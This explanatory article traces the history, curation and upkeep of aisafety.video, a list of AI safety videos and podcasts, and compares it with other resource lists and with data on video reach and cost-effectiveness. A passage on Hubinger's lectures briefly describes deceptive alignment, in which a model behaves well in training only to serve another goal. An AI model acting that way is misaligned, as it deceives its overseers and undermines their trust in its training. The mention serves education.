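# aisafety.video, a curated list of AI safety videos and podcasts

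## What aisafety.video is and who made it

aisafety.video is a web address for a curated list of videos and podcasts on AI safety. The list is a set of links: YouTube channels, podcasts, single videos under topic headings, and some advice for people who want to watch and discuss them in a group. Jakub Kraus compiled it around the end of 2022, when he was involved in running student discussion groups at the University of Michigan.

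AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The people who made and used this list mostly mean catastrophic harm from very capable systems. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Many of the field's shared directories come from Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a volunteer-based group that builds and maintains resources for people working on AI safety. The group's *In-person AI safety communities* describes its work as building digital infrastructure and finding useful tasks for volunteers. AED's founder, who goes by plex, paid for the work himself for years. In late 2023 the group asked for $110,250 on the funding site Manifund to employ three people for a year. The request, *12 months funding for 3 people to work full-time*, describes AED up to then as entirely volunteer-driven, with one self-funded person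 in charge and no outside money. plex was stepping back from management to do research and would stay on as an adviser.

### Earlier collections

Others had gathered this kind of material before Kraus. The earliest relevant list came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money and counts AI risk among its main causes. *Where to find EA-related videos* (MichaelA, 2020) appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 2 March 2020. MichaelA explained that he knew of a good podcast list but of nothing similar for video. He wanted channels, playlists and sites with tens or hundreds of videos each, so he left out individual videos.

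AI was a small part of the list. The section for sources with a primary focus on AI has five entries: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a 2017 conference at Asilomar, Robert Miles's explainers, the AI Objectives Institute, and Asianometry, a channel that MichaelA included for its videos on the supply chain for AI chips. At least two of these were added after the post appeared. MichaelA added Miles, probably the best-known maker of AI safety videos, after a reader suggested him the next day, and added the AI Objectives Institute in December 2021. Another reader proposed the animation channel Rational Animations in February 2022, but it was not added.

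A second collection, from 2022, covered only AI and, unlike the first, gathered videos one by one. *AI Alignment YouTube Playlists*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, offered one playlist of 216 videos that a person could follow without watching the screen closely and another of 366 that relied more on slides. The split was partly for convenience, since a talk without slides works as audio, and partly because the compiler was building a dataset. The compiler had already stored the audio files and YouTube's automatic subtitles in batches of about 90 hours, because the transcription service otter.ai accepted no more than 100 hours per user per month. Other users could help by running batches through their own accounts.

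So viewers looking for a place to start were only one of the intended audiences, and perhaps not the main one. The original order of the videos suggests this, because a reader later rearranged part of the first playlist to begin somewhere sensible and reach the key topics early.

The exact date of that post is hard to determine. The oldest comment that links to it is dated 12 April 2022, but the link may have been added later. One reader replied to the post promising to mention it in an existing overview of YouTube channels. If that overview is the April comment, the playlists may have appeared some weeks after that date.

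### Kraus's two lists

Before the AI safety list, Kraus made "Big list of EA videos", a Google document for EA student groups. The EA group at the University of Michigan had met weekly one autumn to watch and discuss videos, and he wrote the list afterward to save other groups some of the preparation. This was most likely autumn 2022, given how soon the AI safety list followed.

Kraus tried to link to all existing lists of EA videos, though he put a question mark after "all". MichaelA's list was nearly three years old by then and an obvious candidate, so Kraus may have known about it, but that would not show that he built on it. He did borrow on a smaller scale, adding a video course on wild animal suffering and a link to a spreadsheet of EA video creators at readers' suggestion.

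"Big list of AI safety videos" is also a Google document with channels, podcasts, suggested videos, discussion prompts and tips for running a group. Kraus posted it on both the EA Forum and LessWrong. It was online by 9 January 2023, the date of a comment underneath it. At that point it still had very few discussion prompts, and Kraus planned to write more over the following months for the Michigan AI Safety Initiative.

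In the comment of 9 January, a reader linked to the 2022 playlists. Kraus's list had already been published, so the link doesn't show that it was based on them. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy, possibly the same person, mentioned having an older list with a few channels Kraus lacked, such as Mutual Information. Several people were evidently collecting AI safety videos at about the same time and telling each other about it in comment sections, but none of them is on record as having started from another's list.

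Kraus is the easiest of the people involved to identify. In his EA Forum profile, he says he runs an AI safety group at the University of Michigan and links to the Initiative's site. According to Lawfare's *Jakub Kraus*, he later wrote a weekly newsletter and hosted a podcast at the Center for AI Policy, then covered AI for Lawfare as a Tarbell fellow, and is now an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety. That biography doesn't mention the video list, which was a side project from his time in Michigan.

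### How the list got its own address

By the spring of 2023, Kraus's list, a Google document, had a short link. The first dated mention of that link is in *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* (2023), posted on LessWrong on 6 April. In the post, Hamish announced an illustrated map he had drawn of the organisations, blogs, podcasts, channels and funders in AI safety. plex had got the map project started, and an organisation called Nonlinear had paid for it through a bounty.

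At the foot of the post Hamish recommended some other projects that, he wrote, had nothing to do with him. In the EA Forum copy of *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* each has its own credit:

| Address | What it offers | Whom Hamish credits |
|---|---|---|
| aisafety.training | a timeline of training opportunities | plex, using a database from AI Safety Support |
| aisafety.video | a list of video and audio resources | Jakub Kraus |
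| aisafety.community | a list of communities | volunteers in AED |

This is the only explicit statement that the list at aisafety.video is Kraus's. It is safe to infer that it is the same document as his "Big list of AI safety videos", because the author, subject, and mix of video and audio all match, and the two posts are only three months apart.

In the LessWrong copy, Hamish introduces aisafety.training and aisafety.video together as projects of AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people enter the field, and does not mention Kraus. The two versions cannot both be right about who made the video list. The EA Forum version deserves more trust because it is more specific and Hamish revised it after publication, adding the communities page after a reader praised that page. In it, he also passes on plex's request to advertise AED's monthly calls for volunteers, so plex had probably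 seen the credits and was in a good position to correct them.

On that reading, AED did not write the video list. The evidence is mixed on whether AED supplied the address.

plex had a habit of buying addresses for other people's projects. In *Anti-squatted AI x-risk domains index* he listed about two dozen that he had bought, at a cost of around $200 for the first year, so that speculators could not claim them first and sell them on at a markup. His terms were generous. He would point an address at the servers of anyone with a half-decent plan for it, and would hand it over completely once they had built something useful. One of the addresses was aisafety.world, which later became the home of Hamish's map. A short address for Kraus's document would have fitted this scheme perfectly.

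aisafety.video is not in that index, however. Nor does plex mention it in the follow-up post, *ea.domains*, where he names three addresses that he had already put to use: aisafety.training, aisafety.community and aisafety.world. These omissions count for less than they might. In the same post he reports spending $1,542.62 on further addresses for projects that he does not list there, nearly three times what he had spent on the ones he does.

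AI Safety Support may instead have owned aisafety.video. The table in *ea.domains* lists a contact at that organisation for aisafety.tools, aisafety.events and aisafety.me, so it held similar addresses. If it also held aisafety.video, that would explain why Hamish described the list as its project in the LessWrong copy. Or Kraus may have bought the address himself. The owner in 2023 and the current owner are both unknown.

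Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) probably never took over the list, judging by its later accounts of its own work. For its 2024 fundraiser, AED listed ten projects of its own and five partner projects, nearly all with their addresses, but not aisafety.video. It set a low bar for inclusion, counting a flashcard deck, a careers site it had not yet launched, and an index of local groups it had only recently begun managing. It also included aisafety.training, claiming the front end and upkeep but crediting the database to AI Safety Support. If AED's volunteers had been maintaining the video list, AED would surely have included it. It might have left out an address that only redirected to someone else's document, since few people would call that a project.

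On its current, shorter donation page, Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) names four key projects: AISafety.com, which gathers lists of courses, communities, jobs and funders; AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site on AI risk that Rob Miles started; an online course on agent foundations; and the collection of spare addresses. The video list is again absent. *AISafety.com*, the post that introduced that site, credits AED as the origin of the site's communities list, map, list of projects and calendar of events and training, but its credits also omit the video list.

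### Where the address leads now

On the EA Forum in 2023, Kraus (as JakubK) suggested adding a section on related lists to another collection and gave aisafety.video as an example. He did not mention that the list was his.

A later recommendation appears in AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety*, whose podcasts and videos section links to aisafety.video for more videos and to a different page for more podcasts. The article lists a 2025 report among its longer readings, so its editors were still revising it in 2025 or later. But they may have written the line about videos much earlier, which makes it weak evidence that anyone had checked the address recently. The separate link for podcasts is a little odd because Kraus's list covered both.

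AISafety.info also has a document titled *Where can I find videos about AI safety?*, which may be connected to Kraus's list. Both answer the same question, and AISafety.info's editors send people to aisafety.video. The document could be Kraus's list under new management, a replacement to which the aisafety.video address now redirects, or an independent work, but no source confirms any of these.

The document was in use in the autumn of 2025, when Messinger (2025) linked to it in *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?*, a survey of who was making AI safety videos at the time. She called it a thorough attempt and a great resource, though it did not cover the newer, more polished kind of video she was looking for. Messinger works on the video programme of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Her post does not mention Kraus or aisafety.video.

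## How the list selects, sorts and updates its entries

In *Big list of AI safety videos*, Kraus wrote that he intended the section of YouTube channels to be comprehensive. He offered "some" podcasts, suggested videos, discussion prompts and tips for groups in the other four parts of the list.

### What gets in

Kraus aimed to list at least every active channel with videos that "seem worth sharing in an AI safety group". Channels that stopped posting years ago might also be on the list, but he did not commit to finding them all. That limit makes sense for someone choosing videos for regular meetings, but it is slightly odd for a reference list, because a good explanation of a basic idea can stay useful long after its maker stops posting.

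Kraus judged for himself what was "worth sharing" and gave no further criteria. In his earlier list for EA groups, he aimed for completeness only among channels with more than ten videos. He set no minimum for AI safety channels, perhaps because there were fewer to choose from. He put a question mark after "all" when he described the channel section, so he evidently suspected that he had missed some.

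If an active channel is missing from the list, Kraus either didn't know about it, didn't think it worth sharing, or didn't count it as being about AI safety. Readers can't conclude anything from a missing podcast, because he never tried to list every podcast.

The only gap a reader named was the channel Mutual Information. Kraus may have overlooked it, but it mostly teaches statistics and machine learning, so Kraus could reasonably have left it out on purpose. The reader also called their own list somewhat out of date and had not compared the two closely, so their remark is weak evidence that the channel section was incomplete. It does show that people disagreed about what the subject includes.

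The section of suggested videos covers good AI safety videos on channels about other subjects. A list of channels handles these badly because it has to include a whole channel or leave it out. Messinger's 2025 survey has several examples of such videos. Mithuna Yoganathan, who makes videos about physics, made one about *AI 2027*, a forecast about superhuman AI. The science channel SciShow made a video with support from ControlAI, an advocacy organisation. Computerphile, a computer science channel, has posted many videos on AI safety.

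The drawback is that somebody has to watch each video and decide whether to recommend it. Discussion prompts take even longer, because somebody has to write a new set for each video. This may be why Kraus had very few prompts when he announced the list, even though he already considered the channel section more or less complete.

### How Kraus sorted the videos

Kraus named agent foundations, individual researchers, career planning, and rationality as categories for the suggested videos, then added "etc." The categories do not follow a single principle.

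The list groups some videos by topic, such as agent foundations, others by speaker, under "individual researchers", and others by what the viewer is trying to do, under "career planning". Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an intelligent system, which some researchers think they must understand before they can align a very capable one. AISafety.com's page of courses, *Self study*, describes the people drawn to this approach as expecting a lasting solution to require well-specified proposals and strong theory. Rationality, the study of how to reason and make decisions well, is a related subject that many people in AI safety care about, but it need not involve AI.

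An interview in which an agent foundations researcher explains how she entered the field could go under three of these headings. This does little harm in a Google document, since the compiler can paste the same link in several places and readers can search for a name. Mixed headings also suit the requests people make, such as a talk by a particular researcher or something on careers. But they make it harder to see what a collection lacks. If every heading were a topic, a short section would suggest that the topic had few good videos, but a short section under "individual researchers" might only mean that Kraus had filed those talks elsewhere.

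Viewers can't tell from the four categories how difficult or long a video is. The "etc." may cover an introductory category, like the "Intro to EA" one that Kraus's list for EA groups had. Without one, newcomers have to guess from the titles.

Level matters because introductory videos can demand very different amounts from the viewer. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, recorded a series of lectures in early 2023 for fellows of SERI MATS, a training programme for new researchers, and later put them on YouTube. He thought good short introductory videos and good long introductory texts already existed, and he wanted to fill the gap between them. His intended viewer is new to the subject, prefers video to reading, and is willing to spend a lot of time on it.

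The six lectures last about two hours each. They begin with machine learning and instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources. Later lectures cover deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal, and how to evaluate proposals for aligning AI. Hubinger calls his choice of topics highly opinionated. He thinks a learner gains more from one detailed working model of the problem than from a shallow overview of many, so he did not try to survey the field.

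A list sorted like Kraus's would most obviously put these lectures under "individual researchers", perhaps next to a short talk for the general public, with only the speakers' names to tell them apart. A note saying that the lectures take twelve hours and set out one person's view would be more useful to a newcomer choosing between the two. Sorting by slides, as in the 2022 playlists, would not have helped with this choice either, because people could use it to judge whether they can listen while doing chores, but not whether they will follow the argument.

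### AISafety.com's media page

AISafety.com has a page that partly overlaps with this list. Bryce Robertson, who leads AED, launched it with Søren Elverlin on 4 March 2025 under the name "Stay Informed". In *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, Robertson and Elverlin (2025) explained that they made the page because people struggle to keep up with developments and many newcomers want to learn through a particular format, such as books or videos. Visitors can therefore filter the page by format. It offers "top recommended" sources, so it isn't meant to be complete for any format.

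The page is now called *Media channels*. The version of 11 March 2026 has 76 entries, including 14 for YouTube (13 channels and one playlist) and 8 podcasts, so video and audio make up less than a third of the page. The other entries include 17 blogs and 13 newsletters.

Each entry has one format label, which usually works well but omits the second format of a few entries. ChinaTalk is labeled a blog, and only its description mentions its podcast, so a visitor who filters for podcasts will miss it. *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* is labeled only as a podcast, although 80,000 Hours also releases the episodes as videos, according to Messinger.

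The page's filter does not cover difficulty, so visitors have to judge an entry's level from its description, which is a sentence or two long. For example, the list describes Robert Miles as explaining technical ideas to general audiences, and AXRP, a podcast, as interviews with technical researchers about their research.

AISafety.com does label resources by level elsewhere. *Self study* has an "Introductory" category, which includes a 75-minute course from Google DeepMind with recorded talks and exercises. A beginner might want to watch those talks, but won't find them by looking only at the YouTube entries on the media page.

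### What three viewers would find

A beginner with a free evening would probably do better with AISafety.com. Filtering for YouTube leaves 14 entries, and the beginner can use the descriptions to pick a channel, such as Miles's explainers, the animations of Rational Animations, or Siliconversations, which uses stick figures, though they then have to choose a video without help. Kraus's list recommends particular videos, but the categories he named are of little use to someone who has never heard of agent foundations and is not yet planning a career.

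For a student choosing material for a group meeting, Kraus's list is clearly better than AISafety.com's media page. It was made for this purpose and has individual videos, a few sets of prompts and advice on running the group. The media page has no prompts, and the closest it comes to individual videos is one playlist. The student might also use the AISafety.com Reading Group, which meets every two weeks to hear a summary of a recent paper or article and discuss it. The group posts the summaries on YouTube, so another group could watch one and hold its own discussion.

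A researcher interested in agent foundations can go straight to that category on Kraus's list, or look for a particular person under "individual researchers". AISafety.com has no topic filter, so the same researcher would have to start from AXRP, from The Inside View, which includes walk-throughs of papers, or from the channel of FAR.AI, an organisation that posts talks from its events. These are good places to hear about other people's work, but the researcher would have to search each one separately to find an episode on a given question. A policy researcher is better off on AISafety.com, which includes several newsletters on regulation and an AI policy podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

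### Keeping the entries current

Kraus asked readers to help keep his list up to date by commenting with feedback and suggestions, but he announced no schedule for finding new channels or checking whether the old ones were still active.

This approach takes little effort, and it probably works better for additions than for removals. People notice when a favourite channel is missing, but they are much less likely to write in about one that has been inactive for a year, and Kraus's rule depended on knowing which channels were active.

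A list that aims to be complete is also harder to maintain than a selection, which can stay useful for some time without updates. It needs a new entry whenever somebody starts a good channel. AI in Context, an 80,000 Hours channel listed on AISafety.com, is too new to have been in Kraus's original document, since a retrospective on its first two videos came out only in December 2025. Kraus would have had to add it and any other new channels to keep his channel section comprehensive.

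AED met the same problem with its own lists. Robertson (2025), in *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes*, wrote that lists of courses, funders and local groups are useful but generally go out of date. Until then AED had mostly made changes to AISafety.com as it heard about them. In January 2025 Robertson added a schedule of "sweeps", in which the team goes through the whole database behind a page:

| What AED checks | How often |
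|---|---|
| New events and training programmes | twice a week |
| Whether funders are accepting applications | every two weeks |
| Broken links on the map of the field | every month |
| All courses, communities, projects and funders | every three months |

The intervals roughly follow how quickly the information goes out of date. An application deadline is useless the day after it passes, while a course may stay the same for a year. Robertson described the schedule as a minimum and said that AED would keep making immediate corrections. His later comments on LessWrong support this. When people posted about a funding opportunity or a training course, he would reply that he had added it to the relevant page.

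The media page is not on that schedule because AED launched it two months later, but Robertson and Elverlin promised to keep it current and asked readers for suggestions. One reader suggested four newsletters or blogs and three podcasts, and Robertson replied that he had added some of them. A year later, the page listed all three podcasts and every newsletter or blog except Exponential View. Doom Debates, one of the podcasts, is now under YouTube channels.

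Readers also need to see that someone is maintaining a list. After a reader complained that the date of the last update was hard to find on AISafety.com, Robertson moved it to just below the title of each page. This lets visitors judge within seconds whether to trust the entries.

Maintenance has often depended on a person or group caring about a particular part of a list. Robertson has confirmed that AED still maintains the AI safety section of an older database of EA projects, but as far as he knew, nobody was maintaining the rest.

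### Old lectures and new productions

Even a well-maintained list may not have what a given viewer wants. In September 2025, Messinger complained that AISafety.info's *Where can I find videos about AI safety?*, despite its thoroughness, did not meet her need for newer, more urgent videos with higher production values. Her complaint does not necessarily apply to Kraus's list.

The survey she wrote instead is organised by who makes the videos, with sections for organisations, makers of long YouTube videos, people on TikTok, and filmmakers. It often notes what they are looking for, such as a host or a new partner. She updated it in December 2025 and invited readers to ask her for a more recent version. One reader contributed a set of French-language channels, which she copied into the survey. None of those channels is on AISafety.com's page, so even a large, regularly updated list can miss most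 of the channels in another language.

Another reader pointed out that FAR.AI posts recordings of talks. The reply, probably from Messinger, was that such recordings are "a different category", good to have but worth keeping separate. The same distinction resolves much of her complaint about the AISafety.info document. A two-hour lecture from 2023 may be the best way to understand deceptive alignment, and a broad archive is the place to look for it. But a large stock of old lectures mostly gets in the way of someone who wants to hire a scriptwriter, fund a channel or see how the style of these videos is changing, because that person needs to know who is working now.

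## How newcomers and discussion groups use the list

Nobody has published visit counts or a user survey for aisafety.video. The best evidence of how people use it comes from the pages that link to it and from Kraus's account of the meetings he made it for.

### How people reach it

Newcomers can find the list through AISafety.info's article on other introductions to AI safety. The article starts with six recommended texts, which take from ten minutes to six hours to read, followed by quick reads, short introductions, long introductions and overviews of research. The section on podcasts and videos comes after more than a hundred links, and its first line links to aisafety.video. Below that, the article suggests two recorded talks, audio versions of some of the readings, and guests to look for on four podcasts.

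Newcomers can pick from a few suggestions or click through to a much longer list. Those who click through probably already know they prefer video, since all six top recommendations are texts. But the article has no advice on where to start on aisafety.video.

If the newcomer follows the podcast link instead, they get an AISafety.info article with 20 entries in two groups. Eleven entries, such as AXRP and *The Inside View*, have many episodes on AI safety, and nine, such as the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, have fewer. A listener can subscribe to something in the first group and search the second for particular episodes. Seven of the entries are audio versions of blogs, newsletters or forum posts, and an AI voice narrates two of those. The article names the host or narrator of nearly every podcast but doesn't describe the podcasts' content or difficulty. A newcomer who wants descriptions would do better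 with *Media channels*, which has only eight podcasts but describes each one.

Newcomers can also find the list through AI Safety Support's page *Lots of links* (Linsefors, 2024), which describes aisafety.video as "A list of very many videos" and places it below a few YouTube channels. Linsefors last updated the page on 13 December 2024, so it still included the link almost two years after Kraus announced his list. She intends the page for looking up something specific. She advises newcomers who feel overwhelmed to contact AI Safety Quest, a group that offers personal guidance, or to look only at the highlighted links.

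It is hard to say how many people take either route. Around the time of AISafety.info's soft launch in 2023, its team reported on Manifund that the site had received 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days. On another occasion, they put the figure at about 20,000 a month. Both numbers are for the whole site, which has more than 300 articles. Only some of those visitors would have opened the article on introductions, and fewer would have scrolled down to the videos.

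### The weekly video meeting

Kraus was thinking more of groups than of people browsing alone. At its weekly meetings, the University of Michigan's effective altruism group watched a video together, then split into smaller groups to discuss it using a page of prompts.

When Kraus announced his earlier list for EA groups, he divided the work behind each meeting into six jobs: finding a room, picking a video, writing the discussion prompts, ordering food, setting up the projector and running the meeting. A group can book a room once for the whole semester, but the food, the projector and the meeting itself need somebody on the spot. Kraus wanted to reduce the work of picking videos and writing prompts, which one person can do for every group that wants to use the same material.

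He didn't estimate how much time this would save, though he noted that an organiser could also write the prompts on a phone while the video played.

The AI safety list follows the same plan, but it launched with so few prompts that it mainly helped organisers choose what to watch. They had to write most of the questions themselves.

The closest thing to feedback from groups concerns the EA list. Someone from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, added several of its videos to the list and told Kraus that group leaders had found some of them helpful as introductory material. This is encouraging for the format, but the organisation was recommending its own videos, and the leaders had evidently found them without Kraus's help.

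Showing a long video at a meeting has an advantage over sending people a link, because most people who start one on YouTube don't finish it. For the first two long videos from AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, the average viewer watched 29% of one and 35% of the other. People who watch together will mostly see the end, and they can ask about the parts they didn't follow. The first of those videos lasts a little over half an hour, which leaves more time for discussion in an evening meeting than one of Hubinger's two-hour lectures would.

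### Long lists and short ones

A list like this is meant to help newcomers find material they don't know about. When AISafety.com launched, its makers wrote that they often heard from people who had trouble finding the right resources, even though there were plenty of courses, communities and funders. They built the site as a list of lists to solve this problem. One reader replied that opportunities in effective altruism were also scattered, with no central place to look.

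When the makers later announced a redesign, they wrote that the previous version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". The new homepage directs visitors to the pages most relevant to them, which the makers hoped would reduce overwhelm and lead more people to take further steps into the field. They were also considering a chatbot that would suggest resources to fit a visitor's goals, skills and location.

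However, the team's user research is relevant to the opposite worry, that people miss resources they would want. Many regular users knew of only one or two of the site's ten resource pages, and often found the others useful when the team showed them. The announcement doesn't give the number of people interviewed, so it is hard to know how common this was. Cutting the number of pages would not have helped these users. They needed better signs to the existing pages, which the redesign tried to provide through the navigation bar at the top.

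A long Google document could easily have the same problem. A student who opens Kraus's list for the YouTube channels may never scroll down to the advice on running a group.

AISafety.info planned a single overview video with Rob Miles, about 12 minutes long, for its homepage. It had heard that most AI safety content was too technical or too specific, and that people wanted a comprehensive, engaging overview that wasn't too long. Viewers could then go on to material that suited what they already knew.

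A middle option is to recommend a few videos in a fixed order. One sequence on LessWrong starts with two videos of 10 and 6 minutes, then continues with three by Miles, of 18, 23 and 30 minutes, for people who want more detail. All five take about an hour and a half. This would suit most beginners better than a comprehensive list of channels, because someone has already decided what they should understand first. Kraus was trying to help organisers who need a different video every week for a semester, and a short sequence wouldn't be much use to them.

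### How many people the videos reach

Whether using the list brings people into AI safety depends partly on whether the videos do. The available evidence is about individual videos and channels, and doesn't measure the effect of giving someone a list.

Much of it also concerns a broader audience than Kraus had in mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described social video as a change of strategy for AI safety advocates. Over the previous decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously, which also produced candidates for jobs in AI companies, universities and government. The general public was less convinced. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

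AI in Context shows how large the new audience can be. Its first long video was about the *AI 2027* forecast, and its second was about the episode in which Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler". In December 2025, the team published what the two had cost and achieved:

| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
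| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. They acknowledged that they had no good data on who was watching or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards, and they hadn't decided what they wanted viewers to do.

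The team guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because video viewers are less likely to be in the target audience and pay less attention. For the first video, this means that the equivalent of one hour of reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The team thought that even the higher figure compared well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile.

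Links from outside YouTube also seem to have done little to build these audiences. External traffic made up 4% of the total for the first video and 1.1% for the second. When the popular science presenter Hank Green urged his followers to watch the second, the team saw no obvious effect on views, though some people said they had subscribed because of him. If his recommendation made so little difference, a link on a curated list can hardly matter to a video that YouTube is already promoting to millions, though it could matter much more to an old lecture that YouTube rarely recommends.

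### What a minute of viewing is worth

A wider comparison came from Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. Marcus Abramovitch did the calculations. Austin Chen, his co-author, works at Manifund, which had funded AI safety videos and was thinking of funding more. They wanted a common unit, so that donors could compare channels in the way that global health charities compare the cost of a year of healthy life. For each channel they calculated:

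quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Abramovitch used creators' own data where he could get it and otherwise assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The other three are weights:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random member of the human population counts as 1, and people with more influence or resources, or at a turning point in their careers, count for more.
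- Qf is fidelity, or how well the video conveys an important message. One minute of an average Robert Miles video counts as 1.
- Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator most wants people to hear. It runs from 1 to −1, for a video that argues the exact opposite.

Abramovitch then divided the result by the cost of the channel, counting unpaid work at a market rate and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average world wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8.

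The weights account for much of that gap. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel had cost about $1 million over ten years and had been watched for 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. Fidelity is 1 by definition, so the adjusted figure is about 380 minutes per dollar for an evaluator who fully agrees with Miles's message. The weighting raises the channel from about three times as good as paying people to watch to 38 times as good.

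Abramovitch based the weight of 12 on an informal survey of around 50 people, whom he asked about their favourite AI safety creators or which ones they watched. He reported that all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Michaël Trazzi, who makes *The Inside View* and was one of the creators in the comparison, replied that Miles came to mind first largely because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber. Trazzi thought it unreasonable to weight Miles's audience three times as heavily as that of Rational Animations, which had a weight of 4. With that weight, Miles's figure would fall to about 126.

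Trazzi also disputed the data, saying that the viewing time for his short videos was too low by a factor of ten and that his costs were $8,000 rather than $24,000. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch accepted that the data probably contained errors but rejected the lower cost. He raised the figure to $26,000 because Trazzi had made videos for weeks before his grant began. If Trazzi is right about the viewing time and Abramovitch about the cost, the score should be about 120. That is still more than six times the original score, so the ranking of individual channels deserves little trust.

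### Minutes or actions

A few days later, Trazzi published a longer reply in which he called the three weights useful but questioned multiplying them by minutes. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, had argued that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch answered that longer videos are more likely to lead to action, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video of a minute or less. This would be hard to settle with the data creators have, because view counts don't show whether a hundred minutes of viewing came from one person or from many.

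Trazzi argued that if the goal is to get people to act, the formula should count how often they do. He cited a May 2025 Siliconversations video that was entirely about emailing political representatives about AI risk. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Trazzi believed, from talking to the people involved, that a Rational Animations video made with ControlAI had led to far fewer emails from 1.4 million views.

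He therefore proposed replacing viewing time with the number of successful calls to action per view, weighted by how original a video is and how neglected its role is. But he pointed out that an email takes seconds and is easy to count, while a career change may take years and begin with a video that had no call to action. He ended up preferring to compare videos with others that serve the same purpose, whether that is introducing the subject, getting people to act or informing those already in the field.

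This suits a discussion group much better than one overall ranking. An organiser planning a first meeting wants a good introduction and doesn't care what it cost per minute or how many emails it produced.

### What people in the field remember

Another approach is to ask people who already work in AI safety what brought them there. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, several hundred answered a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. More than 60% named a particular field-building project among the main influences on their choice of career. This is good evidence that such projects can affect careers. But field-building projects include far more than videos, and a survey of people who entered the field can't measure how many others watched or attended something and then did nothing.

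The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, surveyed people to test whether news articles and videos made them more aware of the risk from AI. This tests a video's effect more directly, but becoming aware of a risk comes well before working on it.

The most specific figure about YouTube comes from the 2020 survey of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which a reader mentioned in response to Messinger's survey of video makers. Only 17 respondents said they first heard of EA from a YouTube channel, and nine of them cited two French-language channels, Science4All and Monsieur Phi. These numbers are tiny, concern EA rather than AI safety, and predate the recent growth in AI safety video. Still, a list meant to help newcomers may gain more from a few good channels in other languages than from many more in English.
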